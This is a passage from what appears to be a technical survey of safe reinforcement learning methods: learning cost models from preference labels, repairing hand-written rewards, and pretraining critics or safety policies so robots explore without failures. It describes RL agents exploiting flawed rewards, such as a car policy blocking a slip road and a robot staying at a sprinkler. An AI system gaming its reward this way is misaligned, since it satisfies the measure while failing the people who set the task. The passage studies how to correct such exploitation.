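In the two driving tasks, PbCRL's costs were 0.07 and 0.08, below the limit of 0.1, while the Bradley–Terry baseline again exceeded it. Rare, large costs are a weaker explanation here. Li and colleagues compared each model's cost distribution with the true one using the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is zero for identical distributions. On Goal, the distances were 16.8 for PbCRL and 42.7 for the baseline. On the blocked-road driving task, they were 5.9 and 6.0, so something other than the overall shape of the cost distribution must account for the difference in safety.

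Wrong labels also reduced PbCRL's advantage. With 10% noise in the preferences, its distance on Goal rose to 36.8, still well below the baseline's 60.1. With 30% noise, the distance was 82.8, slightly worse than the baseline's 79.6. People judging real behaviour could easily disagree that often, as Safe RLHF's annotators did.

### Freezing the cost model instead of updating it

The most direct evidence on the schedule comes from a version of PbCRL whose cost model stayed fixed after pretraining.

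| Task | Cost limit | True cost, frozen | True cost, updated | Return, frozen | Return, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 22.70 ± 0.84 | 18.50 ± 2.03 | 24.79 ± 1.75 | 23.41 ± 1.08 |
| Push | 35 | 37.48 ± 5.00 | 34.86 ± 3.13 | 3.77 ± 0.67 | 3.20 ± 0.38 |

Updating the cost model brought both policies under the limit but reduced return by about 6% on Goal and 15% on Push. The difference in cost is large compared with the spread across runs on Goal, but on Push it is smaller than either spread and could be due to chance. The spreads for the frozen version on Push are identical to those for the policy trained on the true cost, which may be a copying error.

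The frozen models didn't fail badly. Even the policy trained on the true cost slightly exceeded both limits, and the frozen versions ended only 2.00 and 1.31 above that policy. The favourable pretraining data may partly explain this.

Freezing the model also stopped the recalibration of the dead zone, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of new labels from the effect of a better δ. The width of the dead zone matters a good deal. When the researchers pretrained with δ = 2, the updated version's cost on Goal fell to 16.49, with a return of 22.51. A frozen model with a wider dead zone might also have met the limit, but they did not report testing one.

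The comparison with RLSF and the Bradley–Terry baseline is even weaker evidence about the schedule, because the methods also differ in their losses and in how they use labels. No experiment trains PbCRL's own cost model from scratch alongside the policy. The nearest substitute is PbCRL with δ = 0, which keeps the schedule but drops the main change to the loss. Its true costs were 28.05 on Goal and 42.50 on Push, close to the Bradley–Terry baseline's 26.97 and 41.85. The researchers describe their baselines as "fully online", which suggests that the Bradley–Terry cost model was trained jointly with the policy. If so, pretraining and updating alone did not make the policy visibly safer.

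Removing the dead zone added 9.55 to the cost on Goal and 7.64 on Push, while freezing the model added 4.20 and 2.62, so the form of the loss mattered more than the updates in these two tasks. Li and colleagues also tried keeping the ordinary loss and training the baseline against a stricter limit on Goal. This lowered the true cost but gave a worse balance of safety and reward than PbCRL. A developer without access to the true cost also wouldn't know how much stricter to make the limit.

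### What the convergence theorem covers

Li and colleagues prove that PbCRL converges to a locally optimal policy, on the assumption that the cost model learns much faster than the policy and the policy much faster than λ. The problem that this policy solves is

maximise R(π) subject to Ĉ(π) ≤ 0,

where Ĉ is the learned cost. Nothing in the theorem limits the gap between Ĉ(π) and the true cost C(π). The Bradley–Terry baseline's policy on Button satisfied its learned constraint while breaking the real limit by more than a quarter, and a theorem of this kind would not rule that out.

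The proof also describes the cost model's training without any term for the policy, as if the labels did not depend on the policy's behaviour.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

Developers who can already write a rough rule may not need labels for the first stage. Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, starts from a hand-written reward and learns a correction g from comparisons, so that the policy trains on

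r̂ = r_hand + g.

The correction starts at zero. In each round, a policy trains on the current reward, and an evaluator compares the policy's runs with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. The program then refits g to all the comparisons so far. In most tasks, the policy restarts from the reference policy each round, much like the restarts that worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

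The PBRR experiments cover four tasks with rewards known to produce bad behaviour. In one, self-driving cars merge onto a motorway, and the hand-written reward is the average speed of all vehicles. A policy trained on this reward blocks the slip road, which keeps motorway traffic fast but leaves other cars waiting to merge. The other tasks are setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, giving insulin to a simulated patient, and watering tomatoes in a small grid.

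An ordinary preference loss can fix a wrong ranking in two ways. Suppose the hand-written reward gives 10 to a run that blocks the slip road and 3 to a run that merges properly, and the evaluator prefers the second. The correction could add 8 to the good run or subtract 8 from the bad one. PBRR favours subtraction by adding two penalties to the loss:

w₁ × average of [g(preferred)² + g(rejected)²] over pairs that r_hand ranks correctly

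w₂ × average of g(preferred)² over pairs that r_hand ranks wrongly.

The first penalty discourages changes where the hand-written reward already works. The second discourages changes to the preferred run, so most of the correction applies to the rejected one. The weights on both penalties shrink as comparisons accumulate, which allows other corrections later.

After two rounds, PBRR clearly outperformed every alternative in three tasks and matched the best one in the traffic task. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and correcting the same hand-written reward in other ways. With nine runs per method, PBRR was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round in every task except traffic, and no alternative was significantly better than PBRR after the first comparisons. A program with access to the true reward judged every comparison. Each round used 361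 comparisons in the grid and traffic tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task.

The tomato task shows why the reference policy helps. The hand-written reward is high when the robot stands at a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. A rival method compared only runs from the policy being trained, and all of them headed for the sprinkler. The evaluator preferred runs that watered more tomatoes on the way, so the learned correction raised the reward for those few tomatoes, and the policy never explored the rest of the grid. Comparisons with a reference policy that went elsewhere showed that the mistake was the reward for standing at the sprinkler. A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well.

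PBRR also has a theorem, which guarantees that if the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it performs at least as well as the reference policy on the true reward. The proof requires noise-free judgements, comparisons between all possible runs of the two policies, a correction that fits every comparison, and a policy that is optimal for the corrected reward. The experiments didn't meet these conditions. The reference policy may also be unsafe, in which case performing at least as well as it does doesn't ensure safety.

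The researchers tested whether a repaired reward was useful beyond the run that produced it by using it to train new policies with different random seeds on the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. With the same amount of training as in the repair rounds, the new policies were close to optimal in all three. Longer training improved the pandemic policy and did no harm in traffic, but the insulin policy eventually deteriorated as the reward became exploitable. The researchers advise training a new policy for only as many steps as the repair rounds used.

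PBRR corrects rewards, not costs, but its approach should suit a hand-written cost that is too low because it misses some dangers. Lowering the reward of a rejected run corresponds to raising its cost. A version with a cost limit would also need safety labels.

### How good the first model must be

No experiment has varied the quality of a safety cost model at the start of policy learning and then updated each version on the same schedule. The closest evidence comes from PBRR, which recovered from hand-written rewards that led to very poor policies, including some that undervalued good behaviour, though in the tomato task it then needed more comparisons. When the starting reward was a random neural network, PBRR failed to reach a near-optimal policy in that task. An initial model can apparently be badly wrong in places and still be corrected, as long as it contains some information about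 the task.

Accuracy on labelled runs is a poor test of whether a cost model is ready. On Goal, widening the dead zone from 0.1 to 1 raised accuracy only from 85% to 87%, while the final policy's true cost fell from 27.46 to 18.50. A developer would learn more by checking whether the model's estimated average cost is on the correct side of the limit for several groups of runs, some safe on average and some not. That requires evaluators to judge how bad each failure is, as well as whether it happened.

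### How to divide the labels

PbCRL put 90% of its queries into pretraining, and Li and colleagues reported no results for any other split. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows theoretically that the total shortfall in reward during later preference learning approaches zero as the number of expert demonstrations grows, which favours a large first stage. But this result relies on demonstrations, which show a policy what to do, whereas safety labels only mark what to avoid. It also doesn't give the best way to divide a fixed budget.

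The evidence is better for keeping the old labels once new ones arrive. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating a language model and its reward model. When the reward model was trained only on comparisons between the newest policy's answers and the previous policy's, it became slightly worse, although the policy declined less. Wolf and colleagues also got their best results with preferences from every round.

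The new labels also shouldn't all compare the current policy's runs with one another. When half of PBRR's comparisons were of this kind, early results were worse in the tomato and pandemic tasks, and later results fell in the insulin task. But in the pandemic task, this mixture eventually did better than using only comparisons with the reference policy.

### How often to update

With a fixed number of labels, more frequent updates mean smaller batches. If PbCRL divided its 2,000 later queries among 20 updates, each update would have 200 labelled runs. For a policy that fails in 10% of runs, the measured violation rate would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. With 100 updates, each would have 40 runs and a standard error of nearly 5 points, so noise would often move the dead zone. Li and colleagues don't report the interval they used.

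Frequent updates have worked well for training language models to be helpful. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared several schedules on a model with 9 billion parameters, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges. One schedule collected all the comparisons before policy training, another retrained the policy and the reward model learned from the comparisons after every 25,600 comparisons, and a third updated both after every 64. Both schedules with updates did much better than the one without. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, a version of the third schedule that also chose the most informative pairs of answers matched the first schedule's result with 200,000. Part of that gain therefore comes from choosing better comparisons.

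Frequent updates also made earlier methods of this kind collapse after improving for a while. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number, ε, to the signal that reinforces each answer. That signal had been p − ½, where p is the estimated probability that a judge prefers the answer to its rival. They developed the fix by trial and error for helpfulness, so it may not work for a policy under a cost limit.

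*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* retrains a reward model without new labels, using its original comparisons but giving more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to produce. In a test with one run per setting, retraining after every 100,000 samples gave a better final policy than retraining after every 50,000 or 25,000. The researchers suspect this is because the critic restarts with each new reward model and predicts poorly until it catches up. A cost critic would have the same problem whenever the cost model changed, and might underestimate cost until it caught up.

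Their method raised the win rate of a small summarising model from 62.9% to 73.6% over three runs. Part of this gain came from a second change. Each time the researchers updated the reward model, they also began measuring the policy's allowed drift from its latest version instead of its original one. In a separate single-run test, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. With a safety cost, letting the policy drift further in this way would be risky unless evaluators had labelled the newer behaviour.

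Very frequent updates don't always make the learned model unstable. Hong and colleagues found that their reward model's accuracy held steady throughout training, which they credit to their reliable answer checker.

### Testing on the policy's own behaviour

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* measures distribution shift in a problem simple enough to plot. The reward model agreed with the true reward on pairs of actions from the starting policy. As the policy changed, agreement on pairs from the current policy fell quickly, and the true reward rose and then declined. Developers can run the same check by having evaluators compare new pairs of the policy's runs before each update and counting how often the cost model agrees with them.

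PbCRL's comparison of violation rates is an easier check, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If the cost model misses five unsafe runs and flags five safe ones, the rates match exactly. Counting the missed unsafe runs would reveal the problem, using the same labels. Developers should do this before the cost model trains on those labels, because afterwards it may have memorised them.

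The final policy needs its own test, since it may have changed after the cost model's last update. If evaluators watch 300 fresh runs and find none unsafe, developers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the policy's runs are unsafe. Evaluators also need to judge how severe any failures are, because a policy can meet a limit on average cost despite a severe failure. For example, eleven runs with a cost of 10 and one with a cost of 130 would exactly meet a limit of 20.

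## Learning to predict danger before learning the task

When a policy learns in a simulator, developers may care only about whether the final policy is safe. On a physical robot, any crash during training can break something. The environment often provides a signal when this happens, such as a collision sensor reading, so developers may know the safety cost of each step without asking anyone to judge it. But they still need a way to predict failures before a new policy starts exploring. They can train a cost critic for this, or a safety policy that takes control when danger is near.

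### Why the first failures are hard to avoid

Suppose a critic and a policy both start untrained. Every recorded cost is 0 until the first failure, so a critic that outputs 0 everywhere fits the data perfectly. Until the robot first falls, the data contain no evidence that being at the top of the stairs is more dangerous than being in the middle of a room.

In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2021) argue that critic-based methods can't train without violations because they learn about safety by contrasting safe runs with unsafe ones. On a simple pendulum task, the critic-based methods they tested needed at least 80 unsafe runs. Some states make the problem harder because they look safe but make failure unavoidable. A pole that has tilted too far will fall whatever the controller does, so the critic has to flag the danger earlier, while the controller can still prevent the fall.

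If developers train the critic first, these failures can happen where they do less harm. But a critic's forecast depends on which policy is acting, so it becomes outdated when the policy changes. Suppose a critic learns from a robot that walks slowly along a ledge and slips on 0.2% of its steps. Ten steps then carry a 2% risk of a fall, well below a limit of 10%. If the robot learns to walk faster and slips on 3% of its steps, the true risk over ten steps is 26%, but a frozen critic still predicts 2%.

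### Practising where failure is cheap

Srinivasan and colleagues call their method Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL). In its first phase, the policy learns an easy version of the task while a critic learns to estimate the risk of each action. This happens where failure does little harm, such as in a simulator or on a robot moving slowly. At intervals, the program runs the policy with a screen that blocks any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold ε. The critic trains on a small store of recent screened runs, so it estimates an action's risk given that later actions will also be screened. The program also favours actions just below the threshold, because they show most clearly where the boundary between safe and unsafe actions lies.

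In the second phase, the policy learns a new task in which failure matters. At each step, the program draws several actions from the policy, discards those with a risk above ε, and picks from the rest according to the policy's probabilities. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest risk. A Lagrange multiplier also penalises the policy for proposing risky actions. The published algorithm doesn't update the critic in this phase, so the critic's risk estimates can become outdated as the policy learns the new task.

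The screen has a short horizon. In most of the tests, Srinivasan and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and discounted later failures by a factor of 0.7 per step. A fall that is certain to happen in n steps therefore has an estimated risk of 0.7ⁿ, which is 0.12 for six steps and 0.08 for seven. With an accurate critic, the screen would block an action that made a fall certain within six steps, but not one that made a fall certain in seven. Because of the discount, a threshold of 0.1 also doesn't limit failures to 10% of episodes.

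The experiments covered three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by taking a longer route around them. While learning, it fell into the lava in only 1% of cases. In the second, a four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second had to learn to reach 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, and a policy with the same two-phase training but no critic fell about three times as often. Training lasted 500,000 steps, in episodes of at most 500 steps, so if the 5% refers to episodes, the robot fell at least 50 times.

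In the third task, a robotic hand had to rotate a cube further than it had during practice. SQRL dropped the cube least often of the methods tested, but the policy without a critic performed better at the task. Srinivasan and colleagues say the safety screen can be too cautious on this task.

They also prove that every policy tried in the second phase keeps its discounted risk below ε. The proof assumes that the critic's forecasts are exact and that the practice data cover every state and action in the new task. The new tasks were all fairly close to the practice ones, so the experiments give little evidence of how the critic would perform on a very different task.

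### Learning from recorded failures

Developers can also train a critic on recorded failures, without a practice task. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, collected this data with simple controllers that steered a robot into the nearest obstacle or moved a gripper unsteadily near blocks it could topple. The recordings have to show different ways to fail, but they don't have to show the task being done well.

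The program uses this data to train a critic and a recovery policy, which picks the actions that the critic rates least risky. A separate task policy then starts learning to maximize reward alone. If the critic rates the task policy's proposed action as too risky, the recovery policy acts instead. The critic and both policies continue to update after every step.

So that the task policy can learn from these interventions, the program records each outcome as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it. If the task policy proposes driving forward and the recovery policy reverses instead, the program records the result under "drive forward", and the task policy learns that this proposal makes no progress. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

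Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to violations over all of training. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's in six simulated tasks, and 3 times higher on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. Most of the rival methods had the same pretrained critic and differed in how they used it, so these gains aren't evidence about the effect of training the critic first.

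An ablation on one task is more relevant. A gripper had to lift a block without toppling others. Performance fell a lot without pretraining, but much less when the critic and recovery policy were pretrained and then frozen. This may be because the recovery policy takes over in dangerous states, so the critic's forecasts there depend less on how the task policy has changed.

Pretraining also needed little data in this task. The full set had 20,000 recorded steps, but performance remained good with 1,000 and fell sharply only below that. If violations were equally common in both sets, the smaller one contained about 18 of them.

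The table shows how much data each task had and how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The two figures in the last column are for a recovery policy that acts directly and for one that plans with a learned model of the environment.

| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with violations | Later violations with recovery policy in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% / 86% |
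| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72% / 58% |
| Lifting a block | 20,000 | 363 | 95% / 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 55% / 27% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% / not tested |

When the block-lifting robot toppled a block, the critic had nearly always flagged the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the accident. Some of these warnings may have come too late for any policy to help. On the surgical robot, the critic missed the danger every time. More pretraining data for the critic would therefore be most likely to help the surgical robot, while the block-lifting robot needed earlier warnings or a better recovery policy.

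The recorded violations don't count towards the totals, although they happened in the same environments. Leaving them out is reasonable if people can stage the failures gently, but not if the failure is a high-speed crash.

### Forecasts for a safety policy that stays fixed

A critic's predictions don't become outdated if they concern a policy that never changes. A program can predict what will happen if a fixed safety policy takes over after the next action, rather than what will happen if the learning policy continues.

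In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) train a safety policy and its critics in simulation, where the robot can start in any position, and then freeze them. A second policy then learns to move the robot to any given goal. One set of critics predicts how many steps the safety policy would need to return the robot to a stable state, averaged over the worst 10% of outcomes. Another set predicts how close the robot would come to failing on the way.

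In CartPole, a cart must balance a pole while moving to a target. In the main CartPole test, the safety policy took over when the forecast rose above 70 steps and handed back control when the forecast fell below 30. The cart made at most 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps of exploration. A simulated drone made at most 7 mistakes in a million steps with the version of the method that suited it best, and at most 10 with the version used for CartPole. Some runs had no mistakes.

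The restrictions reduced what the cart learned. It reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for a policy that explored freely, partly because some goals were close to the end of the track. When the safety policy took over above 30 steps instead of 70, no run had a mistake, but the cart reached far fewer goals. The drone reached almost as many goals as the policy that explored freely, though its results varied more.

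The quality of the pretraining had a large effect on the number of mistakes. The researchers trained four safety policies for CartPole and used each in three exploration runs. One allowed no mistakes in any of its runs, while the worst allowed more than 25. All the mistakes in the main test happened after the safety policy had taken control, so the switch had come too late. In a typical failure, the critics' estimates differed widely before the mistake, which suggests that pretraining had rarely covered those states. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose using this disagreement as a warning and continuing to train the safety policy during exploration.

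Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, keep the safety policy fixed but update the forecast. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on stored data. During each episode, it lets the learning policy take an action only if

(cost so far) + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d,

where t is the current step, Q(s, a) is the forecast cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy, and d is the cost limit. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.

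The forecast comes from a learned model of the environment, and the program raises it wherever the model is uncertain. Suppose the limit is 5, the cost so far is 3, the forecast is 1.5 and the program adds 1 for uncertainty. The total is 5.5, so the cautious policy takes over. If later episodes reduce the amount added for uncertainty to 0.2, the total falls to 4.7 and the learning policy can take the same action.

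The learning policy trains inside the model, where it can break the limit harmlessly. A simulated run ends when the cautious policy would have taken over, and the learning policy receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned from there. The learning policy therefore does better by finding a route that earns more without triggering the takeover. A bonus for visiting uncertain states also steers it towards data that would improve the model.

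Wendl and colleagues prove that the policy meets the limit in every episode with high probability. They assume that the cautious policy is safe in every environment consistent with what the developers know at the start, and that the real environment stays within the model's range of uncertainty.

In five simulated tasks, the researchers changed the physics between pretraining and later learning, and SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout. It also stayed within the limit on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car's reward rose to roughly double the cautious policy's. The safety results are for cumulative cost, which the researchers usually averaged over 128 runs, so they aren't directly comparable with the counts of 27 and 7 mistakes.

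### Testing a critic by running its planner

The differences between the four CartPole safety policies became clear only during exploration, when mistakes counted. Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023), in *C-MCTS*, build a test into pretraining. Their policy is a planner that uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible sequences of actions as branches of a tree and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. The critic's job is to cut off branches that would cost too much. Training takes place in a detailed simulator, which would be too slow for the planner to use once deployed:

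1. The planner runs with the reward r − λc, and the program adjusts λ until the average cost is just below the limit. It keeps the runs from every value of λ, so the data include both reckless and cautious behaviour.
2. Several critics train on these runs.
3. The planner runs again with the new critics and without λ. If its average cost is over the limit, the process returns to the first step, with the new critics now cutting off branches while the planner collects data.

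This tests the critics on the states the planner reaches when it relies on them, as well as on stored runs from earlier versions of the planner.

Parthasarathy and colleagues argue that the planner will eventually meet the limit, because it explores any branch whose cost the critics underestimate and so collects the data that correct the error. Overestimates may remain, as in the hot stove effect. Correcting underestimates requires failures, but these do no damage in a simulator. The argument depends on corrected estimates staying corrected, which isn't certain in a neural network.

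The main test used a rover that collects good rocks and has a limited budget for using its sensor. C-MCTS earned more reward than an earlier planner that adjusts λ while it plans, and had fewer violations overall. On a grid of 49 squares, C-MCTS earned a reward of 11.0 with about 1,000 planning iterations per move, while the earlier planner earned 9.83 with about a million.

The rover also shows how a critic depends on the policy that supplied its data. When the planner looked less far ahead during training, the critics learned the costs of its weaker decisions, and the rover exceeded the limit once deployed. A critic that passes the test with one planner may therefore need retesting if the planner changes.

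Safety also depended on how the methods handled uncertainty. C-MCTS ignores a forecast if its critics disagree too much, so the search can still explore that branch. With a strict disagreement threshold of 0.1, C-MCTS discarded most forecasts and the rover exceeded its cost limit, but with a threshold of 0.5 the rover stayed within the limit. SOOPER instead treats uncertainty as extra cost, which is safer when the critics disagree about a real danger.

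The reliability of a pass in the simulator also depends on how realistic the simulator is. In a second test, an agent crossed a grid where wind pushed it down with a probability of 0.3 in some squares. The training simulator used 0.25, and the planner's own simple model had no wind. C-MCTS still avoided the windy route and had no violations in 100 episodes, while the earlier planner, which estimated costs with the windless model, took that route and exceeded the cost limit. The rover, however, had more violations when the training simulator overstated the sensor's accuracy by up to 32.5% than when the error was at most 11.7%.

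### Learning safety and the task together without violations

Developers don't always have to finish training the safety model before the policy. Luo and Ma's method, CRABS, trains a policy, a model of the environment and a safety certificate together, and it had no violations during training in any of four tasks.

The certificate is a function h that marks a state as certified if h(s) ≥ 0. It has to meet three conditions:

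- The starting state is certified.
- No unsafe state is certified.
- From any certified state, the policy's action leads to another certified state, according to every prediction of the environment model.

If all three conditions hold and the model's predictions include what really happens, the policy can never reach an unsafe state, because it starts in a certified state and each step leads to another one. The program can therefore rule out a danger without first encountering it.

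Luo and Ma build the first two conditions into the formula

h(s) = 1 − log(1 + exp(f(s) − f(s₀))) − B(s),

where f is a neural network, s₀ is the starting state, and B is a hand-written function that is close to 0 in safe states and above 1 in unsafe ones. At the start, h is about 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, so the state is certified. In an unsafe state, h is negative whatever f outputs.

Only the third condition must be learned. The program searches for certified states from which the policy might leave the certified region, checking 10,000 candidates at a time. It then adjusts f, and in a separate step the policy, to correct the violations it finds. The environment model consists of five networks, and the condition must hold for all five predictions. A state is harder to certify when these predictions differ, so the certified region is small at first and grows as the model improves.

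To explore, the program considers 100 random variations on the policy's action and takes one predicted to stay in the certified region. If none is, it uses the policy's own action.

In three of the four tasks, the best behaviour was close to the safety boundary, such as swinging a pole as far as possible without letting it drop to horizontal. Luo and Ma also tested SQRL and Recovery RL, giving each 40,000 recorded steps for pretraining. Both still had many violations. They had more than ordinary soft actor-critic, which had no pretrained critic, in the swinging task and about as many in the other three. Half of the recorded steps came from random actions and half from a safe policy, so they may have included few of the skilled, fast swings that later became dangerous. Pretraining a critic may therefore help little when the recorded behaviour differs from what the policy later learns.

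CRABS avoids early failures because it starts with much of the information it needs. It requires a safe initial policy, even if that policy earns almost no reward. Luo and Ma got theirs by training soft actor-critic for 100,000 steps, checking the policy every 10,000 and keeping the first safe version. The reported count of zero violations excludes any from that preliminary run. For two of the tasks, CRABS also started with an environment model trained on 500 safe runs.

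Luo and Ma tested the method only on systems described by two to four numbers. With more, they found it harder to learn an environment model accurate enough to rely on, even for behaviour like that in the training data. They don't claim a formal guarantee, since the search for gaps can miss some and the five networks can all be wrong at once.

CRABS also requires a known starting state and the function B, which identifies every unsafe state in advance. For a pole, B only has to check an angle. But people can judge aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes without being able to define them, so developers would first have to learn B for these from human labels, and any unsafe state B missed could end up inside the certified region.
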